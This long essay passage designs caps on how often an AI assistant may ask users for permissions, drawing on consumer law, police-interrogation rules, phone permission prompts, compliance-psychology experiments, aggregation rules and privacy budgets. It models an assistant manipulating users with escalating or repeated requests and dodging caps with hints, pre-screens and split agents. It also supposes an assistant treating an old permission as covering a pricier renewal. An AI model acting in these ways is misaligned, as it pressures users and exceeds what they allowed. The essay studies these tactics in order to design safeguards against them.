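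The law sets no maximum number of requests and no period after which a count resets, so a platform can't plan its requests to stay just below a limit. But nobody can say in advance whether a third pop-up breaks the law. A user who complains has to show that the repetition impaired their decision, which is seldom possible from one person's experience.

The second paragraph of Article 25 leaves a larger gap by excluding practices already covered by the EU's data protection law or its rules on unfair commercial practices. Repeated requests for personal data, probably the most familiar kind of nagging, will often fall under data protection law. The article also applies only to online platforms, which publish their users' content to the public, so it does not cover an assistant that works privately for one user.

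The Commission issued its first fine under the Act in December 2025, against the social network X, for €120 million. The part of the case based on Article 25 concerned blue ticks that appeared to verify accounts when anyone could buy one. Like Meta's fine, the decision does not establish how many repeated requests are too many.

### Seven calls about a debt

Under Regulation F, which took effect in the United States in November 2021, a debt collector who phones someone about a particular debt "more than seven times within seven consecutive days" is presumed to be harassing them. A collector who stays within that limit is presumed not to be. Either side can argue against these presumptions, for example by showing that the collector made all seven calls in one afternoon.

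An unanswered call usually counts toward the limit, so a collector can use up all seven calls without making seven requests. Once the collector has spoken to the person about the debt, a second limit requires the collector to wait seven days before phoning about it again. The rule therefore allows several attempts to reach someone but roughly one conversation a week. The second limit gives most of the protection to a person who has just said that they can't pay.

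The seven days can begin on any day, so a collector can't use up one calendar week's allowance just before it ends and then start on the next. If the email assistant's allowance of three requests reset each Monday, it could do this by making three on Sunday night and three more on Monday morning.

Several things fall outside the count:

- Texts, emails and letters, although the general ban on harassment still covers them.
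- Extra calls that the person has agreed to within the previous seven days.
- Calls about other debts, so a collector with four medical bills for the same patient could phone 28 times in a week.

The last of these resembles the "same purpose" test in the Digital Markets Act. Both give the asker a separate allowance for each debt or purpose, even though the same person receives all the requests. But an older federal law also lets people tell a collector in writing to stop contacting them, no matter how many debts there are. After that, the collector may write to them only for limited reasons, such as to say that it plans to sue.

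### When a suspect asks for a lawyer

The strictest of these limits applies to the police. In 1976 Robert Edwards, under arrest in Arizona, told officers that he wanted a lawyer before making a deal, and they stopped questioning him. Detectives came to the jail the next morning. He said he didn't want to talk to anyone, a guard told him he had to, and he then incriminated himself.

In *Edwards v. Arizona* (1981), the US Supreme Court ruled that the prosecution could not use what Edwards said when police questioned him again after he had asked for a lawyer. Once suspects in custody have asked for a lawyer, police may not question them further until one is available, "unless the accused himself initiates further communication, exchanges, or conversations with the police". The Court later clarified that the lawyer must be present during questioning. If officers come back too soon, the questioning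 is still not allowed, even if they read the suspect his rights again and he agrees to talk.

Under this rule, a suspect's request for a lawyer applies to later questioning by any officer about any crime. In *Arizona v. Roberson* (1988), a second officer questioned a suspect about a different burglary, without knowing that the suspect had asked for a lawyer three days earlier. The Court held that the earlier request still protected him. An equivalent rule for software would make one refusal bind every agent a company runs.

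This protection depends on a clear request for a lawyer. In *Davis v. United States* (1994), the suspect said "Maybe I should talk to a lawyer", and the Court decided that this was too ambiguous to require officers to stop questioning him. People who feel under pressure are more likely to speak ambiguously, so the rule can fail those who need it most. The one-year limit on gatekeepers has the same weakness when users close a prompt without answering.

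For almost thirty years the rule had no clear end date. In *Maryland v. Shatzer* (2010), the Supreme Court held that police may try again once a suspect has been out of custody for 14 days. It reasoned that this gives the suspect enough time to consult friends and lawyers and to "shake off any residual coercive effects of his prior custody". A fixed period also stops police from releasing a suspect for an hour and starting again. Shatzer was a prisoner whom a detective approached more than two years after he had asked for a lawyer. He had been in prison for another crime the whole time, but the Court treated his return to the ordinary prison population as the end of custody for the purposes of the rule.

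Justice Clarence Thomas objected that 14 days was arbitrary, and the Court cited no experiment to support it. But its reasoning is still useful for designing waiting periods, because the 14 days start only after the pressure has stopped. The email assistant's lockout also lasts 14 days, but by the Court's reasoning that wait would hardly have begun, because the user still answers 40 routine prompts a day.

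The penalty for breaking this rule is also unusual because it removes much of the reason to ask. Police who break the rule generally cannot use the answer as proof of guilt. A company that breaks a limit on consent requests may have to pay a fine, but it might still gain more than it pays.

### The screen before the prompt

Phones have the limits closest to a cap on an AI assistant's requests, because the operating system counts the requests. An app must request access to the user's location or camera through a standard system prompt, which the operating system can block.

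According to Google's guidance for developers, Android 11, released in 2020, and later versions stop showing an app's prompt for a permission if the user taps "Deny" for it more than once while the app is installed. Earlier versions kept asking unless the user ticked a box to prevent it. Leaving the prompt without choosing doesn't count as a denial. Each permission has its own count, and reinstalling the app resets every count.

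Apple is stricter about tracking, which means linking what people do in one app with data from other companies. Its developer documentation calls the tracking prompt a "one-time request". The system stores the answer and shows the prompt again only if the user deletes and reinstalls the app. Users can also turn off tracking requests for all apps at once.

Developers adapted by asking their own question first. Before triggering the system prompt, the app shows its own screen, perhaps explaining that location helps it find nearby shops, with buttons marked "Continue" and "Not now". The app triggers the system prompt only if the user taps "Continue", so it saves the counted prompt for people who have just indicated that they will agree. If the user taps "Not now", the system records no request or refusal, and the app can show its own screen again the next day.

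This can make a prompt look far more successful without persuading anyone. Suppose 1,000 people install an app that gets a single system prompt.

| | Straight to the system prompt | Preparatory screen first |
|---|---|---|
| See the system prompt | 1,000 | 500 |
| Allow | 400 | 400 |
| Acceptance at the system prompt | 40% | 80% |
| Refused, and can't see it again | 600 | 100 |
| Still available to ask | 0 | 500 |

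The acceptance rate doubles although the same 400 people agree. Freedman and Fraser's soap experiment would have shown a similar distortion if they had counted only the women who granted the first request. The developer's real gain comes from the 500 people in the last row. If a tenth of them agree when the app tries again, it has 50 permissions that the cap would otherwise have prevented.

The preparatory screen may also change people's minds. Users who tap "Continue" agree to a small request just before a larger one, as in the foot-in-the-door technique, and the screen lets the developer argue for permission. It can also help users, since the system prompt alone often gives little explanation of why the developer wants permission. An acceptance rate can't separate these effects from the filtering, but an experiment could if it randomly assigned new users to see the preparatory screen first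 or go straight to the system prompt.

Apple and Google give opposite advice about whether a screen shown before a permission request should let people decline. In its design guidelines, Apple tells developers to put only one button on a screen that precedes a request for tracking or protected data, and to make clear that the button opens the system prompt. Google encourages Android developers to explain the request in some cases, and recommends including a button such as "No thanks" that lets people continue without granting the permission.

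Google's version lets people refuse at once, which seems more considerate, but their refusal never reaches the system that keeps count. Apple's version makes them look at a second screen before they can refuse, but the refusal then lasts. It would be better to keep the "No thanks" button and have the app report it to the system as a denial. That would depend on developers reporting honestly, since the system can't easily distinguish a refusal from any other tap inside an app.

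An AI assistant could ask informally without a screen. While drafting an email, it could mention that it could also handle the electricity bill if the user liked. It would make the formal request only if the user said yes, when approval is very likely. If the user said no, neither the weekly limit nor the 14-day lockout would apply. A limit that counts only formal requests would therefore miss most of the asking.

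In March 2025 France's competition authority fined Apple €150 million over how it introduced its tracking prompt. Many apps also had to show a separate consent window to satisfy European privacy law, so their users could refuse tracking once but had to agree twice. Italy's competition authority fined Apple more than €98 million in December 2025 on similar grounds. Both authorities objected to the extra burden on other companies' apps. Neither case was about apps that delay the system prompt until the user seems ready to agree.

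### Refusing in advance

Apart from Apple's general switch, all these limits take effect only once someone asks. Hung proposes a "do not nag" setting that people could turn on beforehand in a browser, device or app. Companies would then have to offer "No" alongside "Yes" and "Not now" when asking for something, and could not ask for the same thing again after a "No".

Hung leaves the choice to users because a regulator would struggle to draw one line for everybody between nags and useful reminders. Hung's model is the US "do not call" registry, which opened in 2003 and lets people opt out of sales calls. People registered ten million numbers in the first four days. When Hung wrote, a company that ignored the registry could face a fine of more than $43,000 for each violation.

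The registry's popularity shows that many people wanted fewer calls, but not how many calls it prevented. Charities, political campaigns and survey companies may still phone, and Hung cites a critic who considers the registry a failure because it stopped only callers who obey the law. "Do not track", a browser setting intended to do the same for online tracking, did worse, as most websites ignored it without consequence.

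Hung therefore wants Congress to back "do not nag" with fines and have the Federal Trade Commission enforce it. But a refusal would last only until a new or improved feature, product or service became available. That exception is reasonable for a service that changes every few years, but software can change every week, and a company could describe almost any update as an improvement. The exception would work better if it required a change in what the user is asked to allow.

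Under a 2020 California law that Hung quotes, companies must "wait for at least 12 months" before asking someone who has opted out of the sale or sharing of their data to opt back in. Californians can opt out through a browser signal called Global Privacy Control. Kollnig (2026) writes in *Digital Omnibus Proposal Could Finally End Europe’s Cookie Banner Problem* that twelve US states now require companies to respect the signal, and that California will require every browser to offer it by January 2027.

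Kollnig, who has worked on this kind of technology, argues that the signal did not make online advertising collapse and that Europe should have kept its own version. The first point is some evidence against the publishers' fears. But the American signal covers only the sale and sharing of data, so its record may not predict the effects of a European setting that would cover cookies more generally.

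Companies that can no longer nag may turn to other tactics, such as confusing buttons or hidden charges. Hung accepts this risk, but replies that the Federal Trade Commission can already act against deception. That answers the worry about deceptive tactics, but it doesn't help much with a preparatory screen that truthfully explains what an app wants and offers "Not now".

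## Which sequences each kind of cap stops

Most existing limits make the asker wait, sometimes a week and sometimes a year. Psychologists have tested waiting more directly than any other part of a cap, because many experiments on sequential requests vary the gap between the two requests. Whether the gap protects the person being asked seems to depend on how they answered the first request.

### Waiting after a yes and after a no

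Arnie Cann, Steven Sherman and Roy Elkes (1975) tested both cases in one experiment. They phoned people on behalf of a road safety organisation and first made either a small request, which people granted, or a very large one, which nearly everyone refused. The large request was to stand on the pavement for two hours counting cars. The caller then asked people to pass 15 brochures on to friends and acquaintances, either in the same call or seven to ten days later.

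Dolinski reports that 62% of a control group agreed to distribute the brochures, compared with nearly 90% of people who had just refused to count cars. When the caller waited after the refusal before asking, only half agreed, but the shortfall from the control rate could be due to chance. People who had first agreed to a small request were more likely to agree to the next one whether or not the caller waited.

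Cann and his colleagues attributed the immediate success of the large request to bargaining and the other three results to self-perception. On this view, people who had said no a week earlier still saw themselves as people who say no. That part of the explanation is weak because it depends on the drop from 62% to 50%. The results show fairly clearly that the large request no longer helped the caller after a week.

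Later reviews agree. *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* found that door-in-the-face worked only when the delay was brief, while the success of foot-in-the-door was unrelated to delay. Feeley, Anker and Aloe found that once the gap exceeded a day, door-in-the-face did no better than the target request alone. A waiting period meant to stop door-in-the-face could therefore be quite short, and two days should do about as much as fourteen.

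A waiting period can also help the asker. In *When Manipulation Backfires*, Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999) made a larger request of people who had agreed to a small one. They varied whether the larger request came immediately or two days later, and whether it came from the same person or someone new. Every combination raised agreement above the control rate except the same person asking again immediately, which lowered it. A two-day waiting period would have ruled out that combination and left the same asker with one that raised agreement.

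A designer can't assume that a waiting period will do no harm, but this doesn't mean that waiting usually helps foot-in-the-door. The second request in the road safety study succeeded without a delay, and the pooled results show no overall pattern.

### Timing the next request by the last answer

Dolinski's 2011 experiment shows most clearly how the earlier answer matters. Students were asked to do two different favours for a blind friend, which were about equally difficult, so neither was an obvious step up or down from the other.

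| Answer to the first request | Agreed to the second at once | Agreed to the second after two or three days |
|---|---|---|
| No | 59 of 102 (58%) | 40 of 103 (39%) |
| Yes | 59 of 98 (60%) | 74 of 97 (76%) |
| Both groups together | 118 of 200 (59%) | 114 of 200 (57%) |

Waiting lowered agreement by 19 percentage points among students who had refused and raised it by 16 among those who had agreed. Chance alone would produce a rise at least that large about one time in sixty. The two effects almost cancel out, so anyone who looked only at the bottom row would conclude that the delay made no difference.

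An asker can exploit this by waiting after a yes and asking again immediately after a no. Across those two groups, 133 of 199 (66.8%) agreed, compared with 48.8% for a direct request.

Alice Tybout, Brian Sternthal and Bobby Calder proposed a theory in 1983 that fits this pattern. They suggested that people deciding on a second request consider both how they behaved last time and how the asker is behaving now. After a yes, their own behaviour favours agreeing again, but the asker seems increasingly demanding, which a delay makes less noticeable. After a no, their own behaviour favours refusing again, but the asker seems to have backed down, which is easiest to notice straight away.

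A compulsory wait after every answer would remove only half of the asker's advantage. It would stop the asker from following a refusal with an immediate request, but the asker would have chosen to wait after a yes anyway. By these figures, success would fall from 66.8% to 57%, still about eight points above a direct request. A wait only after refusals would have the same effect if it also covered requests different from the one refused. For an asker with no strategy, who always made the second request at once, success would fall only from 59% to 57%.

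This is one study with about a hundred people in each group, and no student faced an asker who chose the timing based on the answer. The 66.8% combines the better result from each row, which probably makes the strategy look slightly better than it is.

The rise after a yes may also have an ordinary cause. In the immediate group, students who agreed to the first favour heard the next request when the experimenter came to collect the finished work, and they may not have wanted to do any more that day.

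An earlier experiment gives some reason to suspect this. *Między młotem a kowadłem* (Doliński, 2006), an article in Polish by the same psychologist, describes how a supposed geography student visited 200 homes in Wrocław. He asked people to read a thermometer every morning for five days, or to read a barometer four times in one day, and then asked for the other favour immediately, before they had done the first. Of the 101 people who promised the first favour, 91 (90%) promised the second as well, compared with 60% of the students who had already done theirs.

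Agreeing to a software permission takes a click, so it is more like promising to read a barometer than spending half an hour on a survey. An assistant might therefore gain little by waiting after a yes. The results from the homes in Wrocław also cast some doubt on whether asking again immediately after a no works better than waiting. Of the 99 people who refused the first favour, 40 agreed to the second, about the same share as among the students who had two or three days between requests.

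### Four caps against six sequences

The table assumes that each cap allows at least two requests and counts a change of terms as a request. It also assumes that the lockout covers only the refused request, as the email assistant's does.

| Sequence | Number per period | Lockout after refusal | Waiting period | Lifetime limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foot-in-the-door | Allows it | Never starts | Allows it, and may help the asker | Allows it |
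| Door-in-the-face | Allows it | Stops it only if the smaller request counts as the same | Stops it if longer than about a day | Allows it |
| Low-ball | Allows it | Never starts | Allows it, and may help the asker | Allows it |
| A different request after a refusal | Allows it | Allows it | Probably weakens it | Allows it |
| The same request again | Slows it | Slows it | Slows it | Stops it at the limit |
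| Many small steps | Slows them | Pauses them, if the user refuses one and the next counts as the same | Slows them | Stops them, at a total that depends on their size |

The first four entries in the waiting-period column are based on experiments. Most of the other entries follow from counting requests, and no experiment has tested these caps on permission prompts.

A lifetime limit of one would stop every sequence in the table, since each needs a second request. But the asker would then ask for everything in that one request, and the phone experiments suggest that many people would agree to it. A limit of two or three allows every two-request technique, though it is much better at stopping long series.

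The email assistant's two caps do little against the first four rows, since three requests a week are enough for any of those techniques. A two-day wait between any two requests would be easy to add, and it would deal with door-in-the-face and probably weaken a different request made after a refusal. The risk is that it would also keep the assistant from making the mistake of asking for more too soon after a yes.

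### What makes two requests the same

Every entry in the lockout column depends on which requests count as repeats, and the experiments suggest that similarity is a matter of degree. Almost nobody who refused the museum trip agreed to the zoo trip, which was nearly identical. About 40% of people who refused one set of weather readings agreed to the other. The figure was 58% for the survey and the textbook recording, which had less in common. The control rates also differed, so the comparison is rough, but it doesn't suggest a natural cutoff for what counts as a repeat.

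A narrow definition of "the same request" is easy to get around. If the user refuses to raise a spending limit from $799 to $1,065, the assistant can wait a minute, ask for $1,000, and call it a new request.

A better test for software would treat a new request as a repeat if it would allow anything that the refused request would also have allowed and that the user doesn't already permit. $1,000 would then count as a repeat of $1,065. Standing permission to make payments would count as a repeat of full control of the bank account, because that control includes making payments. Access to the calendar would count as new.

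This test discourages extreme opening requests. If the user refuses to hand over the whole account, the assistant can't ask for any payment permission for 14 days, so a developer hoping for a compromise would do better to start by asking for what it wants.

The test also blocks honest compromises. A user who refuses a limit of $1,065 might accept $850, but the assistant can't suggest it. The refusal screen could include a box where the user can enter a lower amount, so that any compromise comes from them. The box would still encourage people to grant something when they meant to refuse, so it should start empty, and users should be able to choose "No" without filling it in.

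### Hints and changed terms

A question that isn't a request can make people more likely to agree to a later request. Simply Psychology's *Techniques of Compliance in Psychology* describes a 1980 experiment in which Sherman, one of the researchers in the road safety study, phoned people in Indiana. He asked whether they would, hypothetically, spend three hours collecting money for the American Cancer Society. Three days later, someone else phoned and asked them to do it. Of those who had answered the hypothetical question, 31% agreed, compared with 4% of people who heard only the real request.

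That is much larger than a typical foot-in-the-door effect, so we shouldn't expect it elsewhere. But a count of requests would not include the hypothetical question or an assistant's informal offers. Neither a two-day waiting period nor a limit on each asker would have stopped the sequence.

An asker can also make people more likely to agree without a preliminary question, by handing over the materials for a favour while asking for it. Hales tested this in *The Preemptive Presentation Technique*. In one experiment, passers-by on a campus were more likely to complete a survey if the requester put it into their hands. In another, people volunteered more readily for an unpaid weekend study if they already had the sign-up sheet. The technique did not persuade people to vandalise a library book as a joke, although 82% of those who were offered the book took it.

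The four experiments on compliance gave a combined effect of r = .11, with a margin of error that just includes zero, so the technique may not work in general. In software, it would be a payment that the assistant has already filled in, so that the user only has to press "Send". A cap would count this as one request at most, the same as plainly asking whether to prepare a payment.

A stricter cap could count every time the assistant brings up a permission the user hasn't granted, including in hypothetical questions, suggestions and forms filled in ahead of time. It would need an exception for replies, because if the user asks why the assistant didn't pay the electricity bill, an honest answer has to mention the missing permission.

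Software can count changed terms more easily than hints, because it can compare the old permission with the new one. But counting the change doesn't undo the commitment that makes a low-ball work. The students in Cialdini's study got another chance to refuse after learning about the 7 a.m. start, and the technique still worked.

But the commitment has to form before it can work. Macmillan's textbook describes experiments in which the requester interrupted people before they could accept the first offer and replaced it with a worse one. Fewer people agreed than if nobody had made the better offer. Requiring the developer to show all the known terms before the "Allow" button would therefore do more than counting the correction afterwards, though it can't help with terms that really do change later.

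When the terms change after the user has said yes, a different asker might stop the sequence, as in Burger and Petty's experiment. If the phone's operating system, rather than the assistant, presented the new terms, the user might feel less bound by the earlier yes. Nobody seems to have tested this with software.

### Whose requests count

If a limit applies to each agent separately, a developer can make more requests by adding agents. Dividing the requests among agents may also make some of them more effective. Chartrand and colleagues found that a larger request made immediately after a small one backfired when it came from the same person but worked when it came from someone new. A developer could avoid this problem by having the payments agent ask as soon as the user agrees to the calendar agent's request.

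Counting requests by purpose would partly close this gap, because five agents requesting payment access for the same purpose would share one allowance. It would still allow a new request for each new purpose, as the Digital Markets Act does.

A limit for each person, covering every app and company, would come closest to measuring what the user has to put up with, but it would also be the hardest to run. If a user's devices allowed only three permission requests a week in total, a shopping app could use all of them on Monday, and a banking app that needed permission to send fraud alerts would have to wait. Someone would have to decide which requests deserved priority, and the system enforcing the limit would need a record of every permission the user had been asked for.

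A limit for each developer is probably the best compromise. It removes the incentive to split one assistant into five and needs no shared record between companies. It doesn't stop one company's small request from preparing the user for another's, but a cap that did stop this would have to treat unrelated companies as if they worked together.

### Six weeks with the email assistant

These numbers are illustrative. One version of the assistant asks for standing permission as often as its limit of three requests a week and its 14-day lockout allow. The other starts with a $60 spending limit and asks to raise it slightly.

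For the repeated request, the table uses the earlier middle case, in which some users are much easier to persuade than others and 20% agree the first time. For the growing steps, it assumes that the user accepts every increase of a third.

| End of week | Times the assistant has asked for standing permission | Users who have agreed | Times it has asked for a higher limit | Spending limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
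| 1 | 1 | 20% | 3 | $142 |
| 2 | 1 | 20% | 6 | $337 |
| 3 | 2 | 31% | 9 | $799 |
| 4 | 2 | 31% | 12 | $1,894 |
| 5 | 3 | 39% | 15 | $4,490 |
| 6 | 3 | 39% | 18 | $10,643 |

The lockout makes repeating a request much less effective. With neither the lockout nor the weekly limit, the assistant could ask every day, or 42 times in six weeks, and about 80% of users would have agreed by the end. The lockout reduces that to 39%. The true effect is probably smaller, because someone who says no on Monday is likely to have the same reasons on Tuesday, so daily requests would persuade fewer users than the model assumes.

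The assistant can recover some of the lost requests by dividing the target. On the first Monday it asks for standing permission to send email and make payments, then for email alone, then for payments alone. If the lockout compares only the wording, all three count as different. The assistant can repeat the set in weeks 3 and 5, making nine requests where the table shows three, without exceeding three in any week. Under the overlap test, refusing the combined request would also block the separate requests for email and payments, leaving the assistant with three requests in six weeks.

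The same rules hardly affect the growing steps, because every increase is a new request, the user hasn't refused anything, and three requests a week are enough to get from $60 to more than $10,000 in six weeks. This result depends heavily on the assumed step size. If users accept only $20 more each time, the limit reaches $420.

Now suppose the user refuses the first increase in week 4, from $799 to $1,065. Under a lockout that compares exact amounts, the assistant asks for $1,000 the same day. Under the overlap test, it can't ask for any increase until Monday of week 6. If the user then accepts the next three steps, the limit ends that week at $1,894 instead of $10,643. The overlap test is better because one refusal greatly slows the increases, but it depends on the user refusing, and the steps are kept small so that the user won't.

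Other caps would change the second half of the table more than the first. A one-week wait between requests would leave the spending limit at $337 after six weeks. A lifetime limit of ten requests would stop it at $1,065 in week 4. Neither would reduce how often the assistant could ask for standing permission in these six weeks, because the lockout already allows only three requests.

### What caps do well

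Caps work best against repeated requests. Refusing three times in six weeks is much less of a burden than refusing 42 times, even for a user who would never have given in. A user who knows about the lockout can also refuse on Monday without expecting the same question on Tuesday.

Caps also don't depend on knowing why the assistant asks. They limit requests whether the developer wants more data or the model has learned to repeat questions because users eventually agree.

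Caps on how often an AI may ask are also easy to audit. An inspector can automatically check a log that records the time of each request, the permission involved and the user's answer. Deciding whether a message was manipulative takes judgement, and reasonable inspectors would disagree about some messages. Counting requests can't replace that judgement, but it lets inspectors catch a company that asks every day without first having to debate the tone of its messages.

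That advantage shrinks as the definition of a request improves. An inspector can count system prompts without reading them, but has to read conversations to find hints. The overlap test is in between, since software can compare spending limits exactly but will struggle to compare "help with travel" with "manage my bookings". A sensible cap might use the exact comparison wherever permissions have amounts or fixed categories, even though this will miss some overlaps between other permissions.

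### What caps cost

A cap on requests encourages developers to bundle them. Suppose 70% of users would grant access to their calendar and 20% would let the assistant make payments. A developer with one request left may ask for both together, and everyone who agrees because they want to share their calendar also allows payments. The cap has reduced the number of questions, but the remaining one is worse because users can't grant calendar access without also allowing payments.

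The developer could avoid this by using a single screen with a separate switch for each permission. The cap could count the screen as one request, provided every switch starts off. A screen with 20 switches would defeat the purpose, since few people would read it.

A cap will also block some useful requests. Suppose the assistant has used its three requests by Wednesday, and on Thursday an airline cancels the user's flight. The assistant can't ask for the travel account access it would need to rebook the flight. An exception for urgent requests would help, but it would give developers a reason to call more of their requests urgent.

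A settings page listing the permissions a user could grant, which the assistant never brings up, would be less open to abuse. Requests the user starts needn't count toward the cap. The list works for people who know what they want from the assistant, but much less well for someone at an airport who doesn't know the setting exists.

A more serious problem is that an assistant that can't ask may act anyway. If the user once let it "pay the usual bills", and a subscription comes up for renewal at twice the price, the assistant could ask whether the permission still applies or decide for itself that it does. A cap gives the assistant more reason to decide for itself. The email assistant's weekly limit exempts routine questions about single actions, which reduces this risk. A stricter cap that included them would increase it.

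Any cap therefore needs a rule for what happens when the requests run out. The safest rule is that the assistant leaves the action undone and tells the user so. An inspector can't check that the assistant follows this rule from a log of requests alone. If the assistant treats an old permission as covering the more expensive subscription, the log will contain no request for it, and the inspector will find the problem only by comparing what the assistant did with what the user had allowed.

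## Limits on the total granted

A log of requests doesn't show how much access a user has granted in total. An assistant could stay within every cap on how often it may ask and still end up with more access than its user would ever have granted at once. The alternative is to limit the total access granted, regardless of how many requests it took.

Lawmakers have long faced a similar problem, because a rule that applies only above a certain size gives people a reason to split large things into small ones. They usually respond with an aggregation rule, which adds up related steps and treats them as one.

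### Cash, mergers and forests

US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the part of the Treasury that tracks money laundering. Someone hoping to avoid a report might deposit $6,000 in the morning and $6,000 in the afternoon. The eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation* requires the bank to treat these as one deposit of $12,000, even if they were made at different branches, if it knows that both are by or for the same person.

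The total resets each business day, and each bank adds up only its own transactions. FFIEC's *Appendix G*, part of a manual for US bank examiners, gives the example of a customer who deposits $9,900 on Monday and $9,900 on Wednesday. The bank should not assume that the customer is dodging a report, although it may need to look further.

A separate law bans "structuring", which means arranging cash transactions to avoid a report, regardless of the amounts or the number of banks or days involved. FinCEN's *Suspicious Activity Reporting (Structuring)* (2005) confirms that deposits on different days can break this law even though banks don't add them up. The penalty is up to five years in prison, or up to ten in aggravated cases, according to FindLaw's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*.

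The ban on structuring has no time limit that a customer could wait out, but enforcing it requires working out why the customer split the money. A shop may deposit $9,900 every few days because that is what it took in. Banks must report suspected structuring, but Orrick's *FinCEN Issues FAQs Clarifying SAR Reporting Requirements* (2025) explains that an amount close to $10,000 is not enough by itself to require a report.

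Adding up transactions automatically also flags many harmless ones. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 21.5 million reports of large cash transactions and 4.8 million reports of suspicious activity. Of the tax-crime investigations that began with a report of any kind, 89% began with a suspicious activity report and only 9% with a cash report. The cash reports still had some use, since two thirds of all new investigations had a main subject who appeared in one.

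Lowering the reporting threshold doesn't remove the reason to split transactions. In parts of Texas and New Mexico, money transfer and cheque-cashing businesses must now report cash transactions of $1,000 or more. FinCEN also encourages them to report customers who seem to be staying below $1,000 (National Law Review, *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses*, 2026). Meanwhile, the Treasury is considering higher reporting thresholds for banks (PYMNTS, *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*, 2026).

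EU merger control uses a much longer period. Under its main test, the European Commission reviews a merger if the companies' combined worldwide sales exceed €5 billion and at least two of them each have EU sales of more than €250 million, unless they all sell mostly in the same country. When a company buys part of another, only that part's sales count on the seller's side. A large company could therefore try to avoid review by buying a rival one division at a time.

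Chambers' *Merger Control 2025* (2025), a guide for lawyers, explains how Article 5(2) of the EU Merger Regulation stops companies from avoiding review by splitting a purchase into smaller deals. The rule treats deals between the same two parties within two years as one. If a company buys three divisions from one seller in that period, each with EU sales of €90 million, the third purchase brings the total to €270 million and puts all three under review, even though the first two are already complete. The buyer can still avoid this by waiting more than two years between purchases or by buying from different sellers.

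In the third example, from Ireland, EU law required an environmental assessment for projects likely to have significant effects, and let each country set thresholds. Ireland required one only for new forests larger than 70 hectares, counting any adjacent land that the same applicant had planted in the previous three years. Several developers could therefore each plant just under 70 hectares side by side without anyone having to assess the combined forest.

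The Commission took Ireland to court over this and similar thresholds. In *Commission v Ireland* (C-392/96, *Judgment of the Court (Fifth Chamber)*, 1999), the European Court of Justice held that Ireland should have made sure developers couldn't avoid assessment by splitting projects. Ireland had objected that the Commission hadn't proved any abuse, but the Court ruled that the wording of the Irish rules was enough proof.

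One of the Commission's examples suggests why it was right not to require proof of abuse. In the Burren, an area of limestone pavement in western Ireland, a survey found 59 newly cleared sites covering 256 hectares in total. The average site was just over 4 hectares, while the threshold for assessing land clearance was 100. Most of the landowners were probably not trying to avoid an assessment, since none of them would have needed one. Damage can build up without anyone planning it, and so can the permissions a user grants.

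| Rule | What it adds up | Period | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bank reports | One person's cash deposits, or withdrawals, at one bank | One business day | Transactions on other days or at other banks |
| EU merger control | Deals between the same parties | Two years | Deals further apart or with other sellers |
| Irish forestry rule, before the judgment | Adjacent land planted by or for one applicant | Three years | Land planted by other developers |

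The length of the period is a choice. Another US rule requires businesses that take cash for goods or services to add up related payments over 12 months (Code of Federal Regulations, 2013). A limit on permissions needs no such period, because a phone or computer can add up every permission currently in force, regardless of when the user granted it.

### The privacy budget

Differential privacy, a mathematical method for publishing statistics without exposing individuals, provides the most exact limit on a total. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced the method in 2006.

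A hospital might answer questions such as how many of its patients have diabetes. If it gives exact answers, someone can ask for the number with and without a particular patient and learn whether that patient has diabetes. Adding a small random error to each answer prevents this, but someone who asks the same question a thousand times can average the errors away.

The method measures how much an answer can reveal with a number, ε (epsilon). Take two sets of records, D and D′, that are identical except that one includes a certain person and the other doesn't. A procedure M for answering questions meets the standard if, for every set of possible answers S:

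Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) in S]

When ε is small, every answer is almost as likely without the person's record as with it, so the answer reveals little about them. If the hospital gives several answers with separate random errors, the total privacy loss is at most the sum of their values of ε. This holds even if whoever is asking chooses each question after seeing the previous answers.

For example, suppose someone knows every other record and thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain patient's record is included. One answer with ε = 0.1 can raise that to at most 52.5%. Ten such answers have a total ε of 1 and can raise it to 73%, while fifty have a total of 5 and can raise it to 99.3%.

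The hospital can therefore set a budget for the total loss, say 1, and stop answering when the budget runs out. That allows ten answers at 0.1 each or a single answer at 1. A cap of ten answers would control the loss much less well, since ten answers at 1 each would add up to 10.

A budget also fails if it refills too easily. In 2017 Jun Tang and colleagues examined how Apple used differential privacy to collect data from Mac computers. They found that the possible privacy loss, measured by ε, was only 1 or 2 for each piece of data but could total 16 in a day. Apple renewed the budget daily, so the possible loss kept growing for as long as a user took part.

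A limit on the total is harder to apply to permissions than to spending because permissions have no agreed unit. Dollar amounts can be added together, but there is no obvious way to add calendar access to permission to send email. A designer could assign points to each permission, but developers would then look for permissions that had been given too few points.

Adding up the risks of individual permissions also doesn't reliably give the total risk. An assistant that can read email and request password resets could take over the user's other accounts, which neither permission allows alone. The Court noted that even a small project can do significant damage in a sensitive place, and a small permission can likewise matter a great deal. However, a user can withdraw one permission to make room for another, unlike an answer counted against a privacy budget, which nobody can take back.

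### A ceiling on access

A ceiling is easiest to set for money. If the email assistant's user sets a ceiling of $500, increases of a third can raise the spending limit from $60 to $449 by the third week, but the next increase would exceed the ceiling. Without the ceiling, the limit would reach $10,643 after six weeks. A ceiling therefore counters salami tactics directly, however many steps the asker uses and however agreeable the user is.

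The assistant must not be able to ask for a higher ceiling, or raising the ceiling becomes another step in the sequence of requests. The user should set the ceiling before any request arrives and change it only in the settings. This is close to Quinn's advice that the self-torturer choose a stopping point in advance, except that software can enforce the plan more firmly than willpower can.

A ceiling on each payment would be easy to get around, because the assistant could pay a $900 bill in two parts. The ceiling should instead apply to total spending over a period such as the past 30 days. For permissions without amounts, the limit could rule out certain combinations, such as reading email and resetting passwords. Someone has to identify the dangerous combinations in advance, and will miss some.

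The drawback of a ceiling is that the assistant can't make an unusually large payment, even when the user needs it to, unless the user steps in. A single request can still reach the ceiling, so door-in-the-face and low-ball tactics work as before below it. Bank cards commonly have spending limits, but nobody seems to have tested whether a ceiling reduces what people grant to an assistant. It might even lead them to grant more, if they come to see $500 as the normal amount.

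### Asking about everything at once

In a periodic review, the user would see everything the assistant may do and decide whether they would allow it today. After four weeks of increases, they would decide whether the assistant should be able to spend $1,894, without being told that the last step added only $474. This addresses both the foot-in-the-door effect and long series of small steps, because the user compares the total with granting nothing instead of with last week's limit. Merger control works similarly when the last purchase brings all the earlier ones under review.

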